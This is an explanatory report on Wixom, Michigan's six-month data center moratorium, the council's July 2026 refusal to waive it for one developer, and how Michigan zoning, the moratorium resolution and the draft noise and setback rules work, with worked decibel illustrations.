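# The data center moratorium in Wixom, Michigan, and the council's refusal to waive it

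## What the council decided and how Michigan zoning works

On July 14, 2026, the city council of Wixom, Michigan, a suburb of Detroit, refused to exempt the developer Wixom Industrial One, LLC from the city's moratorium on data centers. The moratorium was a six-month halt on accepting, reviewing or approving such projects while the city wrote rules for them. WHMI, a local radio station, reported in *Wixom City Council Denies Request for Waiver to Data Center Moratorium* that the vote was unanimous. In the City of Wixom's *City Council Agenda* (2026), staff had described the request as a waiver to allow the review of one site plan, for a data center at 30625 South Wixom Road. A yes vote would have let the city's planners examine that plan, but it would not have approved the building or exempted any other developer. After the refusal, the moratorium still applied to everyone and was due to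 end on September 24 unless the council acted sooner.

Some news coverage blurred the difference between waiving the moratorium and lifting it. *Wixom residents to weigh in on data center ordinance* (2026), from the Detroit television station WXYZ, reported on the day of the meeting that the council might lift the moratorium. That would have gone much further than a waiver, because it would have opened the city to every data center developer at once.

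### Wixom and its industrial land

Wixom has about 17,000 residents and several large manufacturers, unlike the mostly rural townships where developers have proposed many of Michigan's data centers. Drew Benson, the assistant city manager, told Planet Detroit, a local news site, that Wixom also has more of the infrastructure a data center needs than some other communities do. He cited an underused electrical substation at a former Ford Motor Company site. Substations lower the high voltage of transmission lines to levels customers can use, and a developer who can connect to an existing one may avoid the cost and delay of building another. It is unclear whether this substation could supply a data center. DTE Energy, the electric utility, declined to tell Planet Detroit whether it had spare capacity, so the city is the only source for the claim that it is underused.

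Land is the tighter limit. Benson told the council in November 2025 that the largest available properties in Wixom ran from 38 to 78 acres. In Saline Township, west of Detroit, builders are developing 250 acres for a single data center campus. *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium* (Rajkovic, 2026) reports that Wixom Industrial One had assembled its 54 acres for an industrial park before a Missouri real estate firm suggested a data center.

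### What data centers are and why they come to Michigan

A data center is a building used mainly to house computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove around the clock with fans, chillers or water. Most operators also keep diesel generators on site in case the grid fails. Neighbors' usual complaints about noise and water stem more from the cooling equipment and generators than from the servers. In the City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance* (2026), a summary for residents, the city's planners proposed a definition that excludes server rooms inside other buildings, such as banks or factories.

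Artificial intelligence has raised demand for data centers because it takes so much computation. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering each question from a user takes more computing after that. The chips draw more power than ordinary servers in the same floor space. Projects in Michigan now vary widely in size. A developer proposed a 26-megawatt data center in Allen Park, another Detroit suburb, in 2026, and Google and DTE have announced a one-gigawatt data center, nearly forty times as large. The Saline Township campus, for the software company Oracle and the AI company OpenAI, is a $43 billion project, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

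Developers like Michigan for its cool climate, fresh water and recent sales tax exemption, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan communities are hitting pause on data centers. The clock is ticking*. Cool air lowers cooling costs. The tax exemption matters because the equipment inside an AI data center can cost more than the building, and the owner has to replace it periodically. Michigan Public cited a count of at least 30 AI-related projects, built or under way, and found that at least 52 Michigan communities had moratoriums.

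Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that tech companies favor farmland because it is cheap, but that an industrial area or a brownfield (former industrial land) would sometimes suit a data center better. By that reasoning, Wixom is a more suitable place than most of the townships in the news. But it is also a built-up suburb, where industrial land and houses are close together.

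### One project on its way through the process

Wixom can regulate data centers because the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) lets cities adopt zoning ordinances, which are local laws that set which land uses are allowed in each district and on what conditions. The act also limits this power, in part by restricting exclusionary zoning, which means completely shutting out a lawful land use for which someone has shown a need.

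The company first checks the zoning map to find out which district its land is in. The City of Wixom's *Wixom, Michigan, Code of Ordinances* (2021) has 17 districts, and three matter for data centers: M-1 (light industrial), M-2 (general industrial) and IRO (industrial research office). M-1 is for operations whose physical effects stay inside the district, while M-2 takes heavier operations whose effects the neighbors will feel "to some degree". The old Ford plant has its own district, under the City of Wixom's *Gateway Planned Unit Development District*. If the land is in a residential district, the company needs a rezoning, which only the council can grant.

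Say the land is in M-1. The company then looks up its use in a table, where the city gives each use one of three labels for each district:

- A permitted use is one that the city allows by right if the plan meets the written standards. Warehouses have this label in both M-1 and M-2.
- A special land use needs a public hearing and a finding that it meets standards written for it. Airports and steel furnaces are examples.
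- Anything with the label "not permitted" is out. A hospital can seek special approval in M-1 but has no route at all in M-2.

The 2021 code did not list data centers. The closest entry, a permitted use in both industrial districts, covered computer hardware, software and services and included the words "data processing". If a data center counts as data processing, the company has a right to build one in M-1, provided that its plan meets the standards. Otherwise the use isn't permitted, because the code allows only the uses it lists. In the resolution that created the moratorium, the City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026), the council said that data centers may differ from data processing in their character and their effects on other land. The new rules then in draft would settle the question by making data centers a special land use in M-1, M-2 and IRO.

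#### If the data center is a permitted use

The company's main hurdle is site plan review, in which the city checks a project's layout against its ordinance before construction. The City of Wixom's *Guide to Development* (2025) describes the steps. The company may first meet city staff, who keep the talks confidential as far as public records law allows. It then files its drawings and pays a fee. Staff take ten working days to review the drawings and put the application on the agenda of the planning commission, the appointed body that drafts zoning changes and reviews projects. The city estimates four to six weeks from filing to decision.

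The commissioners have little discretion to reject a site plan. Under Michigan law, a plan "shall be approved" if it contains the required information and complies with the ordinance and other applicable law. The commissioners can't refuse it because they or residents dislike the project. They still have to use some judgment, because Wixom's guide also requires a plan to be compatible with nearby land uses, and reasonable people can disagree about that. A company whose plan is rejected can appeal to the zoning board of appeals or file a new plan.

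#### If the data center is a special land use

The same planning commission decides, but it holds a hearing first and applies looser standards. The company files at least 30 days before the meeting and pays a $600 review fee and a $1,500 deposit, according to Wixom's application packet. The city publishes a notice and sends it to everyone who owns property within 300 feet, at least 15 days ahead.

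Wixom has five general standards for any special land use. The project must fit the master plan, the city's long-range plan for where development should go. It must promote the intent of its district and suit the character of the area. Roads, water, sewers, police and fire services must be adequate for it. It must not harm health, safety or the environment through excessive traffic, noise, smoke or smells "in comparison to permitted uses in the district". That phrase helps an industrial applicant, because a project in M-1 is compared with a factory or warehouse rather than an empty field.

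Standards like these give the commissioners much more discretion than a setback measurement does. But state law requires them to approve a request that meets the standards, and to put their findings and reasons in writing. In Northville Township, another community in the Detroit area, the planning commission denied a special land use, and a circuit court threw out the denial. Hood (2024), writing for the Michigan Court of Appeals, agreed that the commission had not adequately explained its decision, though the appeals court also found fault with part of the circuit court's instructions for the rehearing.

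A more common use of discretion is to approve a project with conditions. The law allows reasonable conditions, such as those that ensure public services can handle the extra load or that protect the natural environment. For a data center, these could include a cap on water use or a wall around the generators.

#### Permits, and who decides what

With its site plan approved, the company still needs permits before it can build. City staff issue these after checking the drawings against the zoning and building codes. The company may also need an air quality permit from the state for its generators.

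For the imagined company the decisions look like this, with the City of Wixom's own time estimates:

| Decision | Who makes it | How much discretion | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning of the land | Council, after a planning commission hearing and recommendation | Wide: the council weighs a list of criteria | 6–9 weeks |
| Special land use | Planning commission, after a public hearing | Moderate: judgment under written standards, with written findings | About 6 weeks |
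| Site plan | Planning commission | Narrow: a plan that complies must pass | 4–6 weeks |
| Zoning permit | City staff | Very narrow: a check against the code | 10 working days |

The council appears only in the top row. Its members write the rules and draw the map, but they don't ordinarily vote on whether a particular data center gets built. (The code does leave decisions on a few uses to them, such as airports and race tracks.) Allen Park divides these powers the same way. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that the planning commission there rejected the 26-megawatt project by 7 votes to 2. The commissioners also wanted a six-month moratorium, but they could only recommend one to the city council.

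Wixom's zoning board of appeals can also grant a variance, which excuses a single property from a zoning rule. To approve a use that the district doesn't allow, the board needs a two-thirds vote and evidence that the owner cannot reasonably use the site for anything the district does allow. The owner of 40 buildable acres of industrial land would have trouble showing that.

### What a moratorium stops, and why its form matters

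A moratorium stops this process before it starts. Wixom's did not change the list of permitted uses, but while it was in force, staff could not put the imagined company's plan on an agenda and the commissioners could not review it, however well it complied.

Cities adopt moratoriums to keep developers from winning approval under the old rules while planners write new ones. Lyon Township, also in Oakland County, adopted a 180-day moratorium in May 2026, too late to affect a 1.8-million-square-foot data center campus it had already approved. Courts consider whether a moratorium's length is reasonable for the work it is meant to allow. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with municipalities on these measures, told Michigan Public that six months to a year is generally defensible but leaves little time to write real rules.

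Wixom's council imposed its moratorium by resolution, a formal decision that takes a single vote. The resolution passed 6–0 on March 24, 2026, and took effect immediately. Changing the zoning ordinance takes much longer. The planning commission has to hold a public hearing and send the council a recommendation, and the council then adopts the change after two readings. With the notice period and a council that regularly meets twice a month, the process takes at least about a month, and a developer could file an application in the meantime.

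Kalamazoo, in western Michigan, instead set out to put its moratorium into the zoning code. *Kalamazoo works to add data center moratorium to zoning code* (Dunmire, 2026) covers the planning commission's September hearing on it. Detroit's council also passed a resolution, but a much weaker one that asked the mayor not to issue data center permits for two years, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council asks mayor to consider data center moratorium* (2026).

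The quick route carries a legal risk. If the zoning ordinance gives a landowner the right to build something, the landowner can argue that the council must amend the ordinance to remove that right, which requires a hearing and readings. In its resolution, Wixom's council called a temporary moratorium a routine and appropriate step while a city considers new rules. Wixom Industrial One sued in federal court on August 7, accusing the city of violating the state zoning act.

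## November 2025 to March 2026: how the moratorium came about and what it says

The dispute began on November 18, 2025, four months before the moratorium, when Keenan Gottschall, a member of the Wixom city council, moved to have the planning commission review the zoning rules for "large scale data centers" and report back with recommendations. The council agreed. The City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance* (2026) page reproduces the motion, which set no deadline and did not stop companies from filing site plans for review under the existing code in the meantime.

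Gottschall told Planet Detroit that Michigan's zoning and planning weren't ready for data centers. He didn't want Wixom to be caught unprepared like Saline Township, where a developer sued over a refused rezoning and got a settlement that let it build, or Howell Township, where residents fought a $1 billion proposal for months. He also said residents feared that data centers would raise their utility bills. Zoning can do only a little about that, because the state regulates electricity rates, but a city can make a developer pay for local infrastructure that its project needs.

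The planning commission took up the request on December 15. Drew Benson, the assistant city manager, expected data centers only on sites of more than 20 acres, and he listed three available sites of about 70, 40 and 35 acres. Citywide rules would therefore affect only a few owners. According to the City of Wixom's *Planning Commission Meeting* (2025) minutes, Benson also said that a developer, not named in the minutes, had already approached the city about marketing a site for a data center, partly because Wixom does not rely on well water.

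### The gap in the zoning code

At the same meeting, city staff warned the commissioners that someone could read the existing code as permitting data centers by right in the two industrial districts, M-1 and M-2. They said there might be "some plausible cause" for that reading, but that other communities had pushed back against it because data centers of this kind did not exist 20 or 30 years ago.

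The council adopted Wixom's zoning code in 2008 without an entry for data centers. Three entries in the City of Wixom's *Wixom, Michigan, Code of Ordinances Title 18 Zoning* (2021) come close:

| Entry in the code | Districts that allow it by right |
|---|---|
| "Design and development of computer hardware and software", with a list that includes "data processing and other computer-related services" | M-1, M-2, IRO (industrial research office), OS-1 (office service) |
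| "Data processing and computer centers" | IRO, OS-1, B-3 (general business), I-S (industrial service) |
| "Business services such as mailing, copying, data processing and retail office supplies" | IRO, B-2 (community business), B-3, I-S |

Wixom Industrial One's land is in M-1, so the company needs the entry on design and development. Dennis Griffin, who represents the company, told the planning commission on February 18, 2026, that data centers were already a permitted use in M-1 and M-2. His lawyer, John Gaber, argued that making this permitted use a special land use would let the commissioners effectively prohibit data centers by refusing them one at a time, which would conflict with the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act. The City of Wixom's *Planning Commission Meeting* (2026) minutes record both statements. The commissioners would still have to approve any project that met the standards,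 but some of those standards are loose enough to give them wide discretion to refuse.

The wording of the code gives the city a better case than Griffin's remark suggests. The M-1 entry begins with "design and development" and appears under the heading "Office and R&D Uses". It can therefore be read as covering offices where engineers design data processing systems, not buildings full of servers. The code also lists "data processing and computer centers", its term for buildings that house computers, in four other districts but not in M-1 or M-2.

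Griffin's side can answer that the M-1 entry ends with "other computer-related services", which is broad enough to cover almost any business that runs computers. It would also be odd for the city to allow computer centers by right in OS-1, a district meant partly as a buffer between homes and busier areas, but keep them out of an industrial zone. The city can reply that a computer center in 2008 was much smaller and quieter than an AI data center. A court could reasonably adopt either reading.

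The city could also face trouble if it wins the argument that a data center is neither data processing nor a computer center. The code would then allow data centers nowhere in Wixom, and a developer who can show a need for one could begin to make an exclusionary zoning claim. If a data center is a computer center, the city has to explain why it is a permitted use in an office district.

The council avoided choosing between these readings. In the moratorium resolution, it acknowledged that data processing was a permitted use in certain districts, but treated data centers as a possibly different use that the city had yet to define. That lack of clarity supports a pause to write rules, but a developer could also cite the resolution as the council's acknowledgment that the code permits data processing. The council quoted only the entry on design and development and did not mention the one for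 computer centers, which more closely describes a data center.

Other communities have had trouble with the same phrase. In Howell Township, trustees still planned to meet about the definition of data processing after the developer withdrew its rezoning request, according to WHMI's *Developers Withdraw Re-Zoning Application for Proposed Data Center in Howell Twp*. Wixom's planners proposed adding a separate row for data centers to the tables and leaving the older entries unchanged, as in the city's June 2026 draft, *An Ordinance to Amend the Wixom Code of Ordinances, Title 18, Zoning*. Until the council adopted such a change, the developer in Wixom could still argue that it had a right to build.

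### The vote on March 24, 2026

By mid-March the commissioners had discussed data centers at four meetings without agreeing on a text. On March 16 they sent draft language back for more work on setbacks, fuel storage and the height of sound walls (City of Wixom, *Planning Commission Meeting* minutes, 2026). Eight days later, Gottschall, by then deputy mayor, asked the council for a moratorium.

He added the item at the start of the meeting, so residents who had checked the agenda beforehand would not have seen it. The first public comment period came after that, so people in the room could still have spoken, but nobody did. The City of Wixom's *Regular City Council Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the whole meeting, which also covered park repairs and landscaping contracts, lasted 31 minutes.

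Gottschall said the planning commission was doing a thorough job but that the ordinance was taking longer than he had expected, and he was not comfortable leaving things open-ended. He also wanted the people drafting the ordinance to ask other communities, in Michigan and elsewhere, how data centers had affected them and their residents.

Councilmember P. Behrmann agreed about the delay and supported the moratorium, but he didn't want it to look as though Wixom was prohibiting data centers, "because that was not the case", and he wanted an ordinance in less than six months. Mayor P. Beagle defended the commission, saying that it was holding public hearings and answering questions, and that he would not want it to rush. Behrmann then said that he wasn't blaming the commissioners and that, from his reading of their minutes, they had not received language they could adopt.

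The other three members present, V. Simmons, N. O'Dea and J. Kennedy, supported giving the commission more time. The members disagreed about whether the commission had been slow, but none opposed the moratorium. In February, at least one commissioner, Michael Dornan, had said that the process was moving too quickly.

The resolution passed 6–0, with T. Gronlund-Fox absent. Afterward a resident, Sam Ziegelman, told the council that he had seen no public information about data centers in Wixom and asked how much the members knew about artificial intelligence. Gottschall replied that the city was trying to get ahead of any concerns and that it had no applications for a data center.

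No one had filed an application, but a project was already known. At the February hearing, Griffin had told the planning commission that he and his partners had spent about three and a half years assembling land for a business park, that someone had recently suggested a data center to them, and that they were comfortable with the idea. Peter Kilty, speaking for the same project, had described its cooling system. Benson attended both that hearing and the council meeting on March 24. The project does not appear in the minutes of the council's debate. Two weeks after the vote, Griffin told the commission that the company intended to build a data center on the land, according to City of Wixom minutes.

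The timing alone does not show whether the council wanted general rules or wanted to stop one company. Gottschall had asked for rules in November, three months before Griffin's appearance, and the delay he complained of was real, so it is hard to argue that the council invented the whole effort to stop one company. But the council did not pause anything until a specific project had come forward, and because the city has so few large sites, a general moratorium was bound to affect mainly that project. A city that wants rules in place before the first application would also have to act at about this point.

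### What the council prohibited

The City of Wixom's *Data Center Moratorium Authorizing Resolution 2026-06* (2026) is two pages long and consists mostly of recitals, the "whereas" paragraphs in which a council gives its reasons. Besides describing the gap in the code, the council said that data centers might interfere with other land uses or substantially affect the environment, public health and safety, and that studying the matter would take several months. It also stated an aim of "ensuring the productive and healthy development of data centers", possibly in designated areas. That matches Behrmann's point that the city was not trying to keep data centers out.

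The operative part has four sections. In Section 1, the city enacts "a blanket prohibition on the establishment and use of data centers", including any approval of such a use, until it has studied and regulated them. The moratorium covers data centers of any size, while Gottschall's November motion concerned only large ones.

The council prohibited data centers without defining the term, and noted in the same resolution that the city had no definition. This makes no difference for a three-building project marketed as a data center, but it could for a manufacturer that wants to add a large server room. The resolution does not exempt server rooms that serve another main use. The planners later proposed such an exemption, but until then a cautious manufacturer would have had to ask the city.

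The resolution's title and Section 1 also differ slightly on what the city could do with an application. The title lists "consideration" among the things the moratorium halts, along with permitting, approval and construction. Section 1 mentions establishment, use and approval, but not consideration. On a narrow reading of Section 1 alone, staff could have reviewed a site plan as long as nobody approved it. The city took the broader view, which is consistent with the title and with the motion the members voted on, which used the same list.

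Section 2 sets the term, and the moratorium can end in three ways:

- Six months pass from the effective date.
- The council adopts a resolution terminating it early.
- The city enacts an ordinance regulating data centers.

The council can also extend the six-month moratorium by resolution. It set no limit on the length or number of extensions, so in March a developer could not be sure how long the wait would last. But each extension would need a new public vote, and the council would find it harder to excuse an unfinished ordinance a second time.

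Ending the moratorium when the ordinance passes makes sense, since the pause exists to allow time to draft it. But the council did not specify whether "enacted" means adopted or in force. An ordinance usually takes effect some days after a council adopts it; the 2008 zoning code took effect fifteen days after publication. If "enacted" means adopted, there could be a short gap in which neither the moratorium nor the new rules applied.

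### The waiver clause

Section 3 allows the council to waive the moratorium at an applicant's request. The council must find that a waiver "would not impact the health, safety, and welfare of the City". It must also deem the waiver reasonable, in exercising its legislative authority over land use "to remain consistent with the City Zoning Ordinance". The wording leaves unclear whether consistency with the ordinance is a separate condition or part of what makes a waiver reasonable.

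Taken literally, the health and safety condition is almost impossible to meet, because any large building affects a city's welfare, if only through its traffic and taxes. The council did not qualify the condition with "adversely" or "substantially", although it had written "substantial negative impacts" in the recitals. It therefore has to decide how much of an effect is too much, and the clause contains no standard for doing so.

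It is also unclear which effects count. An applicant can argue that a waiver harms nobody because it only allows the city to review a site plan, and the commissioners would still have to check the project before anyone could build it. The council can answer that a review may lead directly to construction, because Michigan law requires approval of a site plan that complies with the ordinance. If data centers count as a permitted use, which is the developer's best argument about the code, the council has more reason to be careful with waivers, since the commissioners would have few grounds for refusing a plan that met the existing standards.

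Whether a waiver would be consistent with the zoning ordinance depends on whether "data processing" covers data centers, a question the council had left open in the recitals. If it does, a waiver for a site in M-1 is consistent with the code; otherwise, a waiver would clear the way for a use that the code does not allow there. The council would have to take a position on that question or base its decision on the other conditions.

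The clause provides only that the council "may" grant a waiver, so even an applicant who satisfies every condition has no right to one. An applicant for a special land use is in a much stronger position. The waiver clause contains no deadline, no hearing requirement and no duty to explain a refusal in writing. This leaves the council nearly all the discretion, although state zoning law and the Constitution still limit how it uses that discretion. Such a vague test also makes it easier for a rejected applicant to argue that a refusal was arbitrary.

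### When the moratorium was due to end

Under Section 4, the moratorium took effect immediately, on March 24, 2026. Six months from that date is September 24, 2026.

In a July roundup, Planet Detroit cited the trade publication Data Centre Dynamics and reported that the moratorium was in effect until August. That conflicts with the resolution, under which only a council vote or a new ordinance could have ended the moratorium before September 24.

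When the council took up the developer's waiver request on July 14, the moratorium had a little over ten weeks left. If it had been due to end in August, the developer would have been asking to skip a wait of two and a half to seven weeks.

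## December 2025 to June 2026: drafting the rules for data centers

The planning commission worked on the data center rules for more than six months, before and during the moratorium, and spent most of that time on noise. Matteo Passalacqua, a consultant who serves as the city's planner, wrote the drafts. He told the commissioners on January 21 that he had represented four communities with data center proposals and had started from wording he considered best practice. According to the City of Wixom minutes, Dornan asked that night about adopting a moratorium, and Benson replied that the city didn't need one at its current pace. The council adopted one two months later.

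### From 1,000 feet to 500

In his first draft, Passalacqua barred buildings and mechanical equipment within 1,000 feet of residential property and left the city's noise limits unchanged. He based the distance partly on the inverse-square law, by which sound energy falls to a quarter each time the distance doubles. At the hearing on February 18, Griffin objected that the city required only 800 feet for its heaviest industrial uses. According to the City of Wixom minutes, Passalacqua confirmed that the setback would exclude Griffin's entire site. City attorney Elizabeth Kudla Saarela answered the legal objections from Griffin's side by saying that the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act does not require a city to keep permitting any particular use. The commissioners tabled the draft and asked for more research.

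By March 16 Passalacqua had dropped the setback and proposed noise limits at the nearest residential property line instead. Benson warned that a distance like 1,000 or 1,500 feet could fail in court without a clear health or safety reason. But Commissioner Mark Lada and Cheryl Tacy, the vice chair, asked for a minimum distance as well as noise limits, and Lada pointed out that sound carries differently on foggy and clear nights, according to the City of Wixom.

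The April 6 draft had a 300-foot setback, modeled on one in Fairfax, Virginia, where data centers are common. Passalacqua had also looked into a figure of 1,320 feet from earlier discussions. The City of Wixom recorded that he could find no basis for it except that it equals a quarter of a mile.

On April 20 the commissioners compared maps of 300-, 500- and 1,000-foot setbacks and voted 5–1 for 500 feet. Dornan, who wanted 1,000 to 1,500, cast the only vote against. The City of Wixom minutes contain no calculation behind the 500 feet. Several commissioners preferred it because it would rule out little more land than 300 feet. That makes it a reasonable compromise, but it is not the health or safety reason Benson had asked for. In the same vote, the commissioners declined a council member's suggestion to treat land north of Pontiac Trail differently.

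Darren Brown, an acoustics engineer hired by Griffin's side, told the commissioners that enforceable noise limits protect residents more than setbacks do. If a data center meets the limits, he said, the difference between a 300-foot and a 500-foot setback may be minimal. The commissioners wanted their own expert, so the city hired Soundscape Engineering, where Nathan Sevener is a partner. In *Proposed Data Center Noise Ordinance*, his slides for the June hearing, Sevener (2026) warned that the cooling equipment can produce a steady hum, as well as low-frequency sound that ordinary house walls do little to block.

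Time was also a concern. Benson told the commissioners on April 20 that the moratorium would expire in October, although it was due to end on September 24.

### What the June 3 draft required

The text that went to the hearing was the City of Wixom's *An Ordinance to Amend the Wixom Code of Ordinances* (2026), dated June 3. It defined a data center by its primary function, whether it was one building or a group, and set no minimum size. Benson had told the commissioners that a company might convert an existing building of perhaps 80,000 square feet into a data center, and that the ordinance would cover such conversions.

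The draft would make data centers a special land use in M-1, M-2 and IRO and bar them from OS-1, the office service district. It is less clear whether they would have been allowed in the separate district for the old Ford plant. Passalacqua said in February that the district's rules would make them a special land use there too, but the City of Wixom later told residents that only M-1, M-2 and IRO would allow them.

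An applicant would have to submit written confirmation of electric, water and sewer capacity; estimates of average and peak power demand; and plans for cooling, backup power, fuel storage, truck traffic and security. Benson acknowledged that this was more detail than the city's other zoning rules usually contain. Passalacqua had said in March that the utility letters were for information and that commissioners would not use them as a test for approval.

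**Cooling and water.** Developers could use air cooling, closed-loop cooling (which recirculates the same water), or a hybrid system. Anyone who wanted another method would have to show with data that the project needed it, and design the system to use as little drinking water as possible. The commissioners could cap a data center's daily or annual use of city water. These rules would have required little change to the Griffin group's project, because Kilty had already said it would use closed-loop cooling and bring in extra water from off-site.

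**Generators.** The draft allowed routine tests only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, excluding holidays, and required them to meet the noise limits. It exempted temporary use during a utility outage but did not define "temporary," though Tacy had asked what it meant. Limiting the exemption to utility outages was still useful because it excluded cases like one Sevener described to the commissioners, in which a large data center in Illinois ran on its emergency generators for over a year because of an internal power problem.

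If a project needed utility or other infrastructure improvements, the commissioners could require a development agreement or financial guarantees, and the developer would pay the full cost. In March, Planet Detroit had described a less strict version in which developers would fund improvements in proportion to their projects' impact.

The city could order outside audits of noise and utility use at the operator's expense, and could require continuous monitoring after noise complaints. Penalties ranged from fines to the loss of permits. Benson cautioned that enforcement disputes often end up in court and that an established land use is hard to reverse.

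**Decommissioning.** The draft called for a plan to shut the facility down, remove the equipment and restore or reuse the site. Dornan wanted more detail and a performance bond, which is money the developer guarantees in advance in case it fails to do the work. Benson replied that bonds would be hard to apply consistently, and noted that businesses had moved into former chrome-plating plants in Wixom. The June 3 draft did not include a bond.

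### How the noise limits work

Sound levels are in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the sound energy by ten adds 10 dB and doubling it adds 3 dB, so two machines that each produce 55 dB produce 58 dB together. According to Sevener, people hear an increase of 10 dB as twice as loud and cannot notice a change of 1 dB.

The draft used two decibel scales, dBA and dBC. The dBA scale heavily discounts low frequencies because people hear them poorly, while dBC discounts them much less. Howell Township (2026) defines the two similarly in its own draft rules and notes that low-frequency sound travels and penetrates farther than high-frequency sound. Without a dBC limit, a data center could produce a deep rumble and still have an acceptable dBA reading.

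Both limits apply to the hourly Leq, which is the average sound energy over an hour, expressed as a single level. A short burst therefore counts for less than steady noise at the same level. A machine that produces 65 dBA for six minutes and is silent for the rest of the hour has an hourly Leq of 55 dBA.

Tonal sound has a recognizable pitch, such as a hum or a screech, and is more annoying than a broad rush of air at the same level. Under the draft, a sound was tonal if it met either of two tests. The first was whether someone could hear a pitch. For the second, an engineer divides the sound into frequency bands a third of an octave wide and compares each band with the average of its two neighbors. A band counts as tonal if it exceeds that average by 5 dB at 500 hertz and above, 8 dB from 160 to 400 hertz, or 15 dB below 160 hertz. For example, if the band at 250 hertz measures 50 dB and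 its neighbors measure 40 and 42, the band is 9 dB above their average and the sound is tonal.

If the sound is tonal, every limit drops by 10 dB:

| Where the sound arrives | Ordinary sound | Tonal sound |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 55 dBA and 70 dBC | 45 dBA and 60 dBC |
| Homes, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | 45 dBA and 60 dBC | 35 dBA and 50 dBC |
| Institutions and public parks, at any hour | 60 dBA | 50 dBA |

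Passalacqua compared 40 to 45 decibels to the hum of a refrigerator and 50 to 55 to light rain. The night limit matters most because most of the equipment runs all night. Sevener expected the daytime limit to matter mainly for generator tests. The table has a row for parks, but Benson had said in January that all of Wixom's parks are zoned residential, so a park could fall under either set of limits.

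Wixom's existing noise limits apply at the property line of whoever makes the noise. They are 70 dB by day and 65 dB by night in M-1, and 5 dB higher in M-2. Data centers would have to meet those limits as well as the new ones, which apply at or beyond the neighbor's property line. Sevener set the new limits there because a wall can quiet the sound just behind it while doing less for homes farther away.

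#### Whether the limits are fair

On June 1 Sevener offered the commissioners noise limits of either 60 dBA by day and 50 by night or 55 by day and 45 by night. He said he would choose the stricter pair if he were writing an ordinance from scratch, and the commissioners agreed. In his comparison tables, Phoenix and Canton Township, near Wixom, also have limits of 55 and 45, while Dearborn and Kalamazoo have 50 and 45. Wixom's 10 dB penalty for tonal sound is less common. Most places on his lists have no such penalty or one of about 5 dB, although Illinois and the city of Yorkville, Illinois, also use 10. The penalty lowers Wixom's night limit for tonal sound to 35 dBA, below that of any other local government he listed. He cautioned that the ordinances set different methods and locations for measuring noise.

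Griffin told the commissioners that the limits could probably never be met, and the company later went further, claiming that the rules ruled out any data center. He called the 10 dB penalty a noise reduction of 50 to 90 percent. Both figures are about right, because a 10 dB cut removes 90 percent of the sound energy but makes the sound seem half as loud. Sevener answered that data centers elsewhere had reached similar levels with a 10 dB penalty, though the City of Wixom minutes do not name them.

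Griffin also argued that his neighbors were allowed to be louder than he was. He had taken informal readings of 50 to 60 decibels near Gibson House and 70 to 80 from idling trucks. These readings don't show that a data center would break the limits, which apply to the sound it adds, but they do support a narrower complaint. Where the background is already 50 dBA, a data center contributing 45 dBA raises the total to only about 51, a change few people would notice, though a tonal hum could still stand out. William Day, the commission's chairman, was uneasy about separate limits for one use and suggested applying the new ones to everyone, but the commissioners did not delay the data center rules to settle the question.

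Griffin also asked who would decide whether a sound was tonal. The draft did not say. The first test is loose enough that even a faint hum might trigger the penalty. The frequency-band test is much easier to check, and a city that relied on it alone would have a simpler case to defend.

The draft required three rounds of noise studies. Before special land use approval, the developer would measure existing noise for at least 24 hours near the closest homes in each of four directions and use a computer model to show that the project could comply. Before getting a building permit, it would repeat the modeling with manufacturers' data for the equipment it had chosen. After construction, it would measure again with everything running, and the city would withhold the certificate of occupancy until the results complied. An independent expert would review the studies at the developer's expense.

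### An illustration: distance and noise control

Suppose a cooling machine produces 75 dBA at 50 feet. This is an assumed figure, not one for equipment planned in Wixom. In open air, with no walls or buildings in the way, the level at a distance of *d* feet is:

75 − 20 × log₁₀(*d* ÷ 50)

At 500 feet, ten times as far away, the machine produces about 55 dBA. That just meets the daytime limit but is 10 dB over the night limit, or 20 dB over if the sound is tonal. Ten such machines emit ten times the sound energy, which adds 10 dB and brings the total to 65 dBA, 20 dB over the ordinary night limit.

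Moving the machine from 500 to 1,000 feet away lowers the noise by only 6 dB. One machine would have to be almost 1,600 feet away to reach 45 dBA, and ten machines about 5,000 feet. At 500 feet, the developer could bring the single machine within the ordinary night limit by cutting its noise by 10 dB, for instance with quieter fans and a barrier. If the sound is tonal, removing the hum has the same effect as cutting another 10 dB, because the penalty no longer applies.

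The calculation leaves out weather, hills and sound absorbed by the air, so a real study could give different results. But it supports Brown's point that the limits do more to control noise than the setback does. The 500-foot setback gives residents some protection if a noise study turns out to be wrong, but it can't by itself make a group of loud machines quiet enough.

### An illustration: what a setback takes from a site

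A square site of 54 acres is about 1,534 feet on each side. If residential property began 100 feet beyond one edge and ran along its whole length, a 500-foot setback would reach 400 feet into the site and keep buildings and mechanical equipment off about 26% of it, or 14 acres. The developer could still use that strip for parking, landscaping or ponds.

The next table combines this imaginary site with the assumed machine, placed as close to the homes as each setback allows:

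| Setback from residential property | Share of the site barred to buildings | One machine | Ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | 13% | 59 dBA | 69 dBA |
| 500 feet | 26% | 55 dBA | 65 dBA |
| 1,000 feet | 59% | 49 dBA | 59 dBA |
| 1,500 feet | 91% | 45.5 dBA | 55.5 dBA |

At 1,500 feet, the top of the range Dornan favored, hardly any of the site is left, and one machine is still slightly over the night limit.

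The ban on adjacent sites can have a larger effect than the setback. If the homes touched the edge of the imaginary site, the setback would bar buildings from about 33% of it, but the ban would exclude data centers from the whole property. The draft did not define "adjacent", so it is unclear whether a site across a road from homes would count.

Passalacqua's April maps worked the same way. He outlined in red the parcels next to residential land, which were ineligible, and shaded the parts of other parcels that fell within the setback. The city posted a 500-foot map before the June hearing, but stated in its *Public Hearing Notice* (2026) that the map was only a visual reference and not part of the ordinance.

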